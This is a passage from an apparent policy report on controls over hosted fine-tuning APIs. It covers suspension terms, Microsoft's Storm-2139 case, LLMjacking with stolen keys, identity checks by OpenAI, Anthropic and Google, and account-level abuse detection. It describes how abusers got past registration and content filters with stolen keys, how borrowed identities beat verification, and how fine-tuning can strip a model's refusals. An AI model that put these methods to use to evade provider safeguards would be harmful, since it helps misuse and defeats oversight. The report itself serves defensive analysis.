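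OpenAI's suspension clause became stricter between 2023 and 2025. The 2023 *Business terms* let OpenAI suspend a customer for "repeated or material violations" of its policies, after reasonable efforts to notify the customer and allow a chance to resolve the problem. The May 2025 agreement lets OpenAI suspend a customer for any violation. OpenAI still promises reasonable efforts to give notice, but can skip this when reasonably necessary. The customer's chance to fix the problem now comes after suspension, when OpenAI promises to cooperate in restoring access. According to ConductAtlas, the version dated January 2026 keeps the same three grounds for suspension: a legal requirement, a violation or the need to prevent harm.

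There is a good argument for acting against fine-tuning abuse before giving a warning, because an abuser who is warned can collect many answers from a harmful model before the deadline to fix the violation. But the clause applies equally to a customer whose training file failed an automated check by mistake.

Customers with more bargaining power can get better terms. In an agreement for US government buyers, approved in April 2026, OpenAI gave up the right to suspend service just because a customer had violated its policies. It can still suspend service if the law requires it or to deal with a "security emergency", but only for as long as reasonably necessary. Private companies can also negotiate, and a signed order form overrides the usage policy if the two conflict. Thinking Machines Lab's enterprise agreements also take priority over its standard terms. The published rules therefore apply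 in full mainly to self-serve customers, whom providers know least about.

### Whom broad rules deter

There is little public evidence of how providers use these powers. In 2023, researchers at Stanford examined ten leading developers for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. All ten published the uses they allowed and prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced the rules, and only two gave users any justification for enforcement actions. In April 2024, a Stanford CRFM review of 30 developers' policies also found little or no information on enforcement or appeals. Both studies cover usage policies in general and have no separate figures for fine-tuning. OpenAI's current policy tells users they can appeal but gives no figures on suspensions or successful appeals. Thinking Machines Lab's terms offer no way to appeal other than arbitration.

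One objection to broad rules is that they mostly deter honest customers. Thinking Machines Lab bans any use that "may be harmful or objectionable (in our sole discretion)", and several of its specific bans would affect ordinary businesses. Customers may not upload legally protected data such as health or financial information, so a hospital fine-tuning a model on patient records would need a separate agreement. A security company training a malware detector on malicious code could break the rule against transmitting such code. A criminal with the same code could accept the terms and hope to avoid detection. OpenAI's rules can also worry careful customers, such as the one in *Usage policy violations with fine-tuned model*. The rules ban "unsolicited safety testing", and Stanford CRFM warned that usage policies can discourage independent researchers.

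The argument for broad rules is that people can easily get around narrow ones. If a provider banned only training examples that contained instructions for crimes, an abuser could still remove the model's refusals with examples that look harmless individually. A general ban on circumventing safeguards would cover that dataset. Stanford CRFM similarly argues that catch-all clauses cover harmful content nobody thought to list. It also argues that rules can discourage misuse even when enforcement is patchy, because most companies don't intend harm and will follow a clear policy.

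That last condition weakens the case for sole discretion. Honest companies can follow a broad rule if they can tell what it means, but they can't predict what a provider will find "objectionable". The argument about loopholes supports a wide definition of abuse much more than it supports letting the provider decide alone, without notice or an appeal. OpenAI's policy is also broad, but it allows selected partners to apply for exceptions and customers to contest decisions. These procedures would help the hospital and the security company more than a shorter list of bans would, and a criminal would gain little from them.

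Explaining a suspension is riskier because the details can show an abuser what to change next time. A provider could reduce this risk by giving details only to customers whose identity it has confirmed.

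## Stolen accounts and keys, 2024 to 2026

A provider vets the person who opens an account and requires them to accept its terms of use. A thief who gets into that account skips both steps, but the provider still sees a customer it has already approved.

Software usually connects to a hosted model with an API key, a long random code that it sends with every request. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit over stolen keys, an Azure key has 52 characters and most Azure services use keys by default. A valid key shows only that the sender has the key. Red Sky Alliance, a security group, similarly says that when a thief uses a stolen cloud login, the thief's requests to a model look the same to the service as the customer's own.

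Stolen keys are most useful to a thief when they belong to the customers a provider trusts most. The thief benefits from the customer's good payment history and high usage limits, and can use any fine-tuned models the key can access. Microsoft also lets some approved customers loosen its content filters or turn off abuse monitoring. When monitoring is off, Microsoft stores none of their requests or answers. Someone who stole such a customer's key would probably face weaker filters and leave less evidence.

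A stolen account also lets an outsider use a fine-tuning service that is closed to new customers. OpenAI has not accepted new fine-tuning customers since May 2026, so an outsider now needs access to an existing customer's account.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In July 2024, Microsoft's incident response team learned that someone was using a customer's stolen key to make sexualized images of celebrities. The team revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board, as Microsoft recounted in May 2025. Microsoft calls the group responsible Storm-2139.

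Storm-2139 got around Microsoft's registration requirement for Azure OpenAI by using the keys of several approved customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. When Microsoft filed its amended complaint in February 2025, it did not know how the group had obtained all the keys. In May it said customers had left them exposed on a public platform.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several prices; and users, who made the images. The tools were a simple web page, where users requested images from OpenAI's DALL-E, and a relay server, which passed each request to Azure with a stolen key attached. Users needed neither an account nor programming skills. The group also gave them instructions for making prohibited images, and Microsoft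 alleges that they made thousands. Three of the users Microsoft later found had apparently made nothing that broke its content rules, so they may just have wanted cheap access.

The case concerned generated images, not fine-tuning. The complaint describes only the web page, the relay and ways around the filters, although Microsoft wrote in its posts that the group "altered the capabilities" of AI services, which might suggest retraining. The complaint mentions fine-tuning only in a general description of Azure, as a function of a different API from the one that generates images. According to that description, keys work for both APIs, so the group might have been able to order fine-tuning jobs with the stolen keys, but Microsoft does not allege that it did.

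Microsoft first sued ten unidentified people, in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. Its amended complaint makes seven claims:

- unauthorized access to computers, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act;
- bypassing the technical protections on Microsoft's copyrighted software;
- supplying tools for bypassing those protections;
- false designation of origin, because the images carried metadata naming Microsoft as their source;
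- racketeering;
- trespass on its computers, under Virginia law;
- interference with its customers' contracts, also under Virginia law.

None of these claims is for breach of contract, probably because the defendants were not Microsoft's customers. The usage policy was still evidence that the images were prohibited, but Microsoft had to sue the people who made them under other laws. For each of the two claims about bypassing protections, Microsoft asked, as an alternative to its actual losses, for $200 to $2,500 per act for at least 2,500 acts. For 2,500 acts, that is $500,000 to $6.25 million per claim.

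The amended complaint names four people as defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. The claims against them are allegations in a civil case. Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing to refer members of the group to law enforcement.

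The court had already let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. Masada explained in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the seizure would also help Microsoft find out who was involved and how they made money. After the seizure, and after the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, members of the group blamed one another and published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Some sent the lawyers tips, which helped Microsoft identify defendants. One anonymous tip described a relay with more than 3,500 users, a figure Microsoft has not confirmed.

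Canceling and replacing those customers' keys was Microsoft's simplest measure and may have been its most effective. Microsoft believes the group would otherwise have kept using their accounts after September 2024. It also expected the group to start again with any new keys it could steal, and it alleges that Yuen had built a version of the relay for Google's cloud, using what appeared to be stolen Google credentials. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases up to June 2026, mentions arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for other groups, but only the seizure of domains for Storm-2139.

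### A growing trade in stolen access

Security researchers call the theft of paid access to language models "LLMjacking". In May 2024 Sysdig, a cloud security company, estimated that an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day if nobody noticed. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised that estimate to more than $100,000 four months later, as thieves moved to newer, more expensive models. MSSP Alert, a trade publication, reported an actual case in which the victim owed $30,000 after three hours.

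By 2026, actual losses had reached the estimated levels. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in March, thieves took an API key from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and used about $600,000 of its credits before anyone noticed weeks later. METR was not paying for the credits, so it did not lose that money. The thieves used the key to run publicly available models, not to train one. *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (The Hacker News, 2026) adds that a later campaign against METR failed to reach its internal data.

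The newest figures come from Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on November 2 and based on cases investigated by its security firm Mandiant. Some victims ran up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the victims were in North America, South America and Asia Pacific, in industries from banking to transport, and that the cases involved several providers. Some losses reached $1 million before the victim cut off access, according to *LLMjacking* (David, 2026). *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the same research, describes half a million requests in eight hours, or about 17 a second. These are the worst cases, and Google's investigators mostly see incidents serious enough for a company to call for help, so the figures are a poor guide to a typical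 theft.

Thieves often resell the access. A service called Jet Night offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, and Google believes it runs on stolen keys. Other resellers open accounts under false identities. Sysdig found that demand came partly from people banned by a provider and people in sanctioned countries. They may be able to get around these restrictions for about $60 a month.

The trade has also become more organized. Techzine reports that the AI security company Pillar Security ran decoy AI servers that recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Pillar attributes the sessions to a campaign in which some participants searched for exposed AI services and others tested or sold access to them. Many of the targets were servers their owners had left open, so the thieves did not always need a key.

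### Little sign of fine-tuning on stolen accounts

None of these thefts is known to have involved hosted fine-tuning. *LLMjacking*, a video summary, describes intruders downloading a model to a hijacked machine and fine-tuning it there, but gives no actual case. This is also a different kind of theft, because the intruder steals computing power to train a publicly available model. The company that made the model is not involved and has no fine-tuning job to refuse.

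The closest case is a pair of breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies and trains models on their data. In the first, attackers used stolen internal credentials to reach secrets, such as passwords and keys, that a few customers had stored with Fireworks. In the second, they broke into an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines. From there they ran what Fireworks called an "unauthorized workload" (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

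杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese report on Fireworks' notice of November 9, writes that the attackers reached billing records and, for a small number of customers, parts of datasets and the weights of unfinished models. The attackers apparently wanted access tokens to resell. 杨 does not describe the workload as a training job, so this looks like theft of customers' training material rather than misuse of the training service. The theft could still matter for safety, since no provider can monitor a stolen copy of a model.

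Fireworks responded by restricting fine-tuning for all customers, including innocent ones, to secure its systems. It temporarily turned off self-serve uploads and downloads of training datasets and moved some training to more isolated machines, but kept another training service open.

The lack of known cases of fine-tuning abuse on stolen accounts is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Victims and providers discovered most of these thefts because of large bills or prohibited images. METR missed $600,000 of use for weeks, so a customer, especially one who regularly fine-tunes models, could easily miss a twenty-cent fine-tuning job.

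### What better key security would have changed

Leak scanning would have helped most against Storm-2139. Thieves run programs that search public code for keys that developers left there by mistake. A provider or code-hosting site can run the same kind of search and cancel the keys it finds, but it has to act fast, because Red Sky Alliance says that attackers start using an exposed cloud login within minutes. Leak scanning would not have stopped the Fireworks attackers, who took secrets from inside the company's systems.

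Short-lived keys limit the damage from any theft. Microsoft advises customers with live products to replace keys with temporary tokens tied to the company's login system, or at least to regenerate their keys regularly. A key that expired after an hour would have been nearly useless by the time it reached a message board. METR's thieves would have lost access long before anyone noticed them, unless they could also get into the system that issued new keys. At $100,000 a day, an hour of stolen use costs about $4,200. An hour is still long enough for a small fine-tuning job, which can finish in 15 minutes, but the finished model stays on the provider's servers, so a thief whose key has expired needs another one to use it.

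Customers can also keep the permission to create fine-tuning jobs separate from the permission to use a model. This is probably the best of these defenses against fine-tuning abuse. Most software that uses a model never needs to train one, so a company could remove the fine-tuning permission from nearly all its keys with little disruption. Doing so would have made no difference for METR or in the Storm-2139 case, where the thieves wanted only ordinary use. Sysdig's findings support separating permissions in general. Thieves at first used models already switched on in a victim's account, but by September 2024 they were using stolen cloud credentials to switch on others.

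The same principle applies to keys that a company gives its suppliers. After the Fireworks breaches, *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) advised companies to limit what each key can open and which networks can use it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. Some of those records contained other credentials, which an attacker used to tamper with a software extension that Cursor distributed. Cursor might have prevented this by giving Fireworks a narrower key or removing the credentials from the records. Limiting the key to certain networks would help less if the attacker was working from the supplier's own machines.

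Spending limits would have reduced the largest losses, but only if customers had set their own. OpenAI's highest self-serve tier allows $200,000 of use a month, which a thief could spend in two days at the rates Google reported. A limit would have helped METR only if it covered free credits. If a customer sets a low limit, a thief who uses it up also shuts down the customer's own product until someone raises the limit. No practical limit would block a small fine-tuning job.

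An alert about unusual use would probably have saved METR several weeks. But Uber told customers that its alerts never went off when an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's license data. For fine-tuning, a provider could use a simpler alert that does not depend on volume, such as a message whenever an account orders its first fine-tuning job or a job comes from an unfamiliar location. A customer who never ordered the job would recognize the problem at once. This works only if someone reads the message and the thief does not control the inbox.

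### What it costs the victims

Microsoft alleges that Storm-2139 drained the balances of paying customers. Victims may have to bear such losses themselves, because a provider's terms can make customers responsible for all activity on their accounts. A small company that owes $100,000 may then depend on the provider choosing to refund the fraudulent charges.

Other victims lose data. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, was a Fireworks customer, though its users may never have heard of Fireworks. The attackers accessed transcripts of AI chats from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, according to *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026).

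A victim can also lose the account. According to its complaint, Microsoft emails a customer after confirming abuse and usually lets the customer explain or fix the problem. It may skip this step and suspend the customer if the abuse is severe or repeated, and an intruder's activity can easily be both. With Storm-2139, Microsoft determined that the keys were stolen, replaced them and helped the customers improve their security.

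Google appears to have been less helpful to a customer who described their case on its developer forum. In *Paid Tier 3 Gemini API User Suspended for “Hijacked Resources”*, the customer says Google suspended a paid project for "abusive activity consistent with hijacked resources" and gave no clear technical details. The customer denied any intentional abuse and had started replacing keys and checking logs. An intruder may have been using the project, but the suspension may instead have been a false positive, because the customer had been sending requests through a self-hosted relay, which could look much like a reseller's. The post gives only the customer's side, and the project involved ordinary use of Gemini models, not fine-tuning.

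Suspending a hijacked account stops the charges, but it also shuts down the victim's business. Canceling the stolen key does less damage and is often enough when the thief has only used existing models. It would not be enough after a harmful fine-tuning job, because the new model would still be in the victim's account and any other working key might give access to it. The provider would also have to disable the model and check whether the thief had created more keys or uploaded other training files.

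## Identity verification, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organizations that use its API to prove who they are. Those that pass become "verified organizations" and can use models and features that OpenAI withholds from others. OpenAI said it introduced the check because a small minority of developers were using the API in ways that broke its policies (Singh, 2025, *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*).

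A month later, OpenAI began requiring this status for one type of fine-tuning. This is the clearest public case of an identity check on fine-tuning itself. The checks that Anthropic and Google introduced later apply to ordinary use of their services.

### OpenAI's check, step by step

In 2025, customers started the check from their organization's settings page. Customers documented the process in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenAI required customers to provide a payment method, even if they had already bought credits, and then sent them to Persona, an outside identity-verification company.

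Persona asks for a government ID, such as a passport or driver's license. OpenAI's customers had to photograph the ID live and could not upload an existing file. According to Persona's description, which one customer quoted in the thread, the company compares the details with official databases and with other information the person has supplied. The person then takes one or more selfies. Software checks for signs that a live person is in front of the camera and compares the face with the portrait on the ID.

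Several customers in the thread got stuck. One person's license photo was blurry, and every new attempt led back to the same expired link. Persona told customers to contact OpenAI, and OpenAI's support chat didn't solve the problem. The thread doesn't show how often verification failed, because people rarely post on a forum to say that a check went smoothly. An AI safety researcher who verified an organization in mid-2025 found the process fast, and OpenAI accepted the result immediately.

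By 2026, OpenAI had added business verification. Depending on the product, it now asks for business verification, identity verification or both, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*. A business gives its legal name and address. OpenAI may also ask for a tax or registration number, official documents and evidence that the person submitting them is authorized to do so. It may check this information against government records and screen the business for legal and other risks.

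Businesses must also be ready to describe their activities or how they intend to use OpenAI's services. This brings back part of the application form that OpenAI dropped in 2022, but OpenAI doesn't mention checking the answer against what the customer later does.

OpenAI then approves the submission, declines it or asks for more information. OpenAI says that nobody can manually override the result and that it doesn't give further details about individual decisions. A customer who fails keeps their existing access. Approval for one product may not carry over to another, and some products also require a separate review. OpenAI may still refuse access to a customer who passes Persona's part of the check. In the forum thread *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a customer says that this happened after Persona verified their documents on August 8, 2025.

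### From one organization every 90 days to one per person

Under the April 2025 rule, an ID could verify one organization every 90 days. A single passport could therefore verify up to five organizations within a year, on days 1, 91, 181, 271 and 361. If OpenAI banned a verified organization, this rule alone did not prevent the person who had verified it from using the same passport to verify another within three months.

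The 2026 rule allows each person to verify only one account or organization. It does not let them verify another after a waiting period, and OpenAI warns that multiple attempts may lead to blocked access. The earlier wording applied the limit to each ID, which may have allowed someone to verify one organization with a passport and another with a driver's license.

The newer rule makes a ban much harder for an abuser to recover from, because getting a second verified organization now requires another person's help. It also helps link accounts if OpenAI can recognize a document or face it has seen before.

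Verification is harder for honest people with more than one organization. In *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a customer had used their ID on a personal account and then could not verify their business, which needed the newer models. A reply told them to try another ID or wait 90 days. Under the 2026 rule, waiting would not help, and a colleague would have to verify the business unless the product accepted business records alone. A freelancer who sets up accounts for several clients would have the same problem. *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, an analysis by the market research firm Forrester, suggests that OpenAI wanted to tie each developer to a single organization because this makes organizations easier to vet.

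### Who could use reinforcement fine-tuning

In May 2025, OpenAI opened reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini to verified organizations. o4-mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates* notes that it was the first of the company's reasoning models that customers could fine-tune.

In ordinary, or supervised, fine-tuning, the model learns from the customer's example answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer instead supplies questions and a grader, which can be a piece of code or another model. The grader scores the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that score well. According to OpenAI, Accordance, an early user of the method, improved a model's performance on tax and accounting work by 40%.

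The same announcement added a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, to supervised fine-tuning without mentioning verification for it. Customers on every paid tier could already use supervised fine-tuning on much stronger models, including GPT-4o. One customer replied that showing a government ID was slightly too risky for them and thanked OpenAI for adding GPT-4.1 nano. This customer could not use reinforcement fine-tuning but could still train a model on any file that passed the automated checks.

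OpenAI did not explain the difference. It probably did not intend the ID requirement to stop customers from removing refusals, because the requirement did not cover supervised fine-tuning, which Qi and colleagues had shown is enough to remove them.

A more plausible aim was to limit what customers could teach a model to do. Supervised fine-tuning requires good example answers, so the model mostly learns things that a person or another model can already do. With reinforcement fine-tuning, customers only have to recognize a good answer, so in principle they could train a model to do a harmful task better than they can.

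OpenAI may also have wanted to protect o4-mini from competitors. Singh mentions a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had taken large amounts of data through the API in late 2024, possibly for distillation. According to *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, when o3 and o4-mini came out in April 2025, customers on tiers 1 to 3 could not use either model without verification. Customers on tiers 4 and 5 could, but had to verify to stream summaries of the model's reasoning. These summaries could help a competitor train its own reasoning model.

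The fine-tuning rule was stricter than this. If the April rules still applied in May, a tier 5 customer already using o4-mini without an ID had to show one to train it. OpenAI therefore made a separate decision about reinforcement fine-tuning rather than just extending the model's existing rule. Both explanations fit that decision, and OpenAI may have had both reasons.

Reinforcement fine-tuning was also slow and expensive enough to put off some abusers even without an ID check. Training cost $100 an hour, and a tier 5 customer could run four jobs a day by default. The safety researcher's smallest job had 14 training examples and took two hours, partly because of OpenAI's checks before and after training. OpenAI asked customers for a passport to use reinforcement fine-tuning, but not to use supervised fine-tuning, which was much cheaper.

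In May 2025, OpenAI offered two fine-tuning methods and required ID for only one. Comparing them could have helped test whether identity checks reduce fine-tuning abuse, but OpenAI's announcement and help page include no figures on how many organizations failed the check or how many verified organizations submitted harmful jobs. Even with those figures, it would be hard to separate the effect of the ID check from the effect of price.

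### What a document and a face can prove

A successful check shows that a document appears genuine and that the person in it was in front of the camera, but not what that person intends to do. The safety researcher used reinforcement fine-tuning to train o4-mini to write jokes, but someone with a harmful project and a valid passport could have passed the same check.

The check also does not show who will use the account afterwards. One person's ID can verify an entire organization, and employees who receive keys later may never verify their identity with Persona. A thief or someone who buys the account will not do so either.

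A provider could reduce this problem by asking for a new selfie before each fine-tuning job. This would stop a thief who had only the key, and it would not interrupt most customers much, because they order training much less often than they send requests to a model. It would not stop an account holder who was willing to help an attacker, and it would be awkward for companies that start training jobs automatically.

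Verification is more useful once a provider has found a harmful model by other means. The provider can then connect the fine-tuning job to a real name, which it can give to the police or use to recognize the same person later. Forrester lists this among OpenAI's likely reasons for requiring verification, along with blocking developers from certain countries and enforcing usage limits.

### Anthropic and Google

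Anthropic began introducing identity checks for Claude in April 2026. Like OpenAI, it uses Persona and asks for a physical government ID and sometimes a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the check usually takes less than five minutes. Customers may have to complete it to use certain capabilities, as part of routine checks, or for other safety and legal reasons.

OpenAI's check mainly controls access to particular products. One important use of Anthropic's check, as the company has described it, is to give people already under suspicion a way to keep their accounts. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that the policy change covering ID checks concerned a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and would let them appeal. The new policy took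 effect on July 8 and, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, applied only to consumer accounts, not to the company's developer platform.

Anthropic also offers more help when a check fails. Customers get several attempts, can then ask staff to look at the problem, and can appeal if they lose their accounts. But the consequences can be worse than at OpenAI, where someone who fails keeps their existing access. Anthropic's help page lists four possible reasons for banning an account after verification: repeated policy violations, opening the account from an unsupported location, other breaches of the terms, and being under 18.

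There is much less evidence about Google. In *Gemini API blocked because AI Studio identity verification is pending (Hackathon Deadline)*, a developer reported that every request to Google's Gemini models was failing while an identity check was in progress. The error was for an empty prepaid balance, so the identity check may have been unrelated.

In November 2026, Google expanded a weaker check, verification by text message, after it wrongly disabled a developer's account. The developer suspected the ban was for using Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, but Google said it was unrelated to AI use and was a mistake by its systems for detecting hijacked accounts (Sharma, 2026, *A Google account ban just went viral*). *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Google restored the account and hopes text messages will let more people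 resolve such mistakes themselves. Verification by text message confirms that someone controls a phone number, which helps against hijacking but doesn't establish who they are.

### Reports of bans after Russian passports

Claude is not officially available in Russia. On October 1, 2026, users there began reporting that Anthropic had blocked their accounts, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). One was a manager at the Russian technology company Yandex, and another said they had paid $200 a month for more than a year. Anthropic's emails cited suspicious signals that indicated a breach of its rules.

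Later that month, Russians outside Russia reported that their accounts had been banned after identity verification. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen with a four-year visa for New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. The user said that Anthropic charged them for a subscription and, two days later, blocked the account immediately after they uploaded a Russian passport. Russians in Georgia and Armenia reported similar experiences. One published an email, apparently from Anthropic, saying that automated systems had found many signals of policy violations and that staff had reviewed them.

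All of this comes from users. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza published its report on October 29. The next day, Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) noted that nobody had independently confirmed that nationality alone caused the bans, or that the email was authentic. Anthropic's published rules list supported countries and regions but do not mention citizenship.

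Anthropic may have been enforcing its location rule. A Russian who opened an account in Moscow and later moved to Georgia would have created it from an unsupported location, which is one of Anthropic's four reasons for a ban. Users also told Meduza that the bans affected Russians abroad who had no residence permit. A passport shows someone's citizenship but not where they live, so if Anthropic treated a Russian passport as a sign of living in Russia, it would wrongly ban many emigrants.

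China is also on Anthropic's list of unsupported regions, but the experiences of Chinese customers don't suggest a simple ban by passport either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some people lost their accounts after showing Chinese passports, while others kept theirs. One user passed a check on October 31 but lost the account after a second review on November 12. An updated policy took effect that day. It excludes people and businesses in unsupported regions, and companies elsewhere controlled by owners in those regions. Anthropic had published no total for identity checks or closed accounts by then.

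These reports show how an identity check introduced to prevent abuse can also enforce rules about where a company does business, though none of them involves fine-tuning. A person with a Russian passport and no harmful purpose may be more likely to lose access than a malicious person with a passport from a supported country.

### A borrowed identity for 4,000 rubles

By late November, middlemen in Russia were charging 4,000 to 5,000 rubles (about $50 to $63 at 80 rubles to the dollar) to get a Claude account through verification, according to Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026). They recruited citizens of Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, often construction workers, and paid them a small fee to verify other people's accounts with their own documents. Buyers could still lose their accounts later.

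The report rests on one Telegram channel, Baza, and doesn't give the number of customers. It also concerns ordinary use of Claude, and many buyers may only have wanted a service they couldn't get legally. But the method it describes would also defeat identity checks other than Anthropic's. The document is genuine and the face matches it, so better detection of fake passports wouldn't help.

This price roughly indicates how much verification would add to the cost of fine-tuning abuse. At $50, a borrowed identity costs 250 times as much as Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning job. Unlike a higher price for training, this expense falls only on people who need a false identity. It might put off someone who is just curious, but probably not a criminal, since resellers already charge about as much for a month of stolen access.

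OpenAI's rule of one account or organization per person would make the trade harder to sustain. Each worker's ID could be used for only one verification at OpenAI, so middlemen would have to keep finding new people. Under the 90-day rule, they could have hired the same worker again every three months.

### The comparison with banks

Forrester sees OpenAI's check as part of a wider trend toward connecting online accounts to real people, along with age checks on gambling sites and the "know your customer" rules that require banks to identify their customers.

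The argument for similar identity checks is stronger for fine-tuning than for ordinary use. Content checks are less reliable for fine-tuning, so a provider has more need to stop banned users from returning. Verification would also inconvenience fewer people, because far fewer customers train models than use them.

After identifying a customer, a bank must keep monitoring the account and report suspicious activity to the authorities, and regulators inspect how well it does this. AI providers' checks lack equivalent requirements. The providers have mostly written their own rules, and customers have to take their word for how well the checks work. Anthropic's November rule on ownership brings it a little closer to banks, which also have to find out who controls a company.

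Privacy is the most common objection. Customers have to trust Persona as well as the AI company, and a stolen passport image or face scan does more lasting damage than a stolen password because people can't change their faces. *Anthropic to Require Identity Verification for Certain Capabilities on Claude*, a thread on a privacy forum, notes that Discord dropped Persona after user protests and a reported data exposure in February 2026. Anthropic's policy also covers facial geometry templates, which The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* says may count as biometric data under some US state laws.

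In response to some of these concerns, Anthropic says that Persona holds the images and that Anthropic doesn't copy them, although its staff can view them when reviewing an appeal. It also says that it doesn't train models on them and that its contract allows Persona to use the data only to provide the check and improve its fraud prevention. These promises restrict how the companies can use the data but don't remove the risk of theft.

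One customer in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* argued that OpenAI's check broke an Oregon law on scanning driver's licenses. The law they quoted restricts reading data encoded in a license's magnetic strip or barcode, so it's unclear whether it covers photographing the card.

Verification also excludes people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI accepted IDs from more than 200 countries and territories in 2025, but it warned that some organizations would not be eligible, and it does not accept digital IDs. Other people have valid ID but don't want to submit it. A solo startup developer wrote in the same thread that the ID requirement, along with other problems, had led them to start preparing alternatives to OpenAI.

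Customers excluded by identity verification can still fine-tune models with publicly available weights on their own machines. This makes exclusion less serious for honest customers, but it also limits how much safety verification can provide, because abusers can do the same. Verification is therefore most worthwhile for models that are well ahead of the freely available ones.

### What the law requires

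In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers and have their foreign resellers do the same. The proposal would also have required the companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. In practice, a company would have had to ask all its customers to find out which were foreign.

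The proposal was a poor fit for hosted fine-tuning because it covered services on which customers run software of their choice, whereas a customer of a service like OpenAI's supplies only data and settings. A fine-tuning job with ten examples would also have been far too small to trigger the reporting duty. In January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the duty to report AI training. He left in place the 2021 order on which the identity checks were based.

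The government took a more drastic step on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement applied to foreign persons anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that the government did not publish the letter, although an official confirmed it to Bloomberg.

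Anthropic shut off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans, to make sure it complied with the US order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had started checking IDs two months earlier, but only for some users, so it probably could not reliably tell which customers were foreign. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concludes that AI companies now need to consider controls for assessing their users' nationality.

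Commerce ended the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. The directive had applied to all access to the two models, not specifically to fine-tuning, and ended about four months before the reports that users were banned after submitting Russian passports. But a company that once had to shut off every customer has a good reason to collect passports before the next order, whether or not a law requires it. Anthropic lists legal obligations among the purposes of its check without naming a law. OpenAI has justified its own check by citing misuse of its API.

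## Detecting abuse across jobs and accounts, 2025 to 2026

Knowing who a customer is doesn't help much until the provider has some reason to suspect them. The training data is the obvious place to look for one, but checks on single examples cannot catch every harmful job, as Davies, Winsor and colleagues showed in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, a 2025 paper from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

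If every example in a harmful dataset can pass inspection, the provider has to look for evidence in the examples' combined effect on the model, what the customer has tried before, or what other accounts are doing. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of ways to control AI models in use, gives another reason to look beyond the model, which is that controls on the surrounding platform can survive fine-tuning that removes controls dependent on the model's internals.

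### Three levels of detection

Whole-job auditing examines one fine-tuning job's full dataset and finished model together. Account-history monitoring follows one account's jobs and requests over time. Account linking compares accounts to work out which of them one operator controls. Each level has its own signals:

| Level | Signal | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Whole job | Number of violating examples in the file | In use for fine-tuning |
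| Whole job | Finished model's answers to test questions | In use for fine-tuning |
| Whole job | Data and finished model investigated together | Only proposed |
| Account history | Repeated rejected uploads | Only proposed |
| Account history | Patterns across many requests | In use for ordinary requests |
| Linked accounts | Working hours, language, work on the same code | In use for ordinary requests |
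| Linked accounts | Shared payment methods, synchronized traffic | In use for ordinary requests |
| Linked accounts | Shared devices, matching training datasets | Only proposed |

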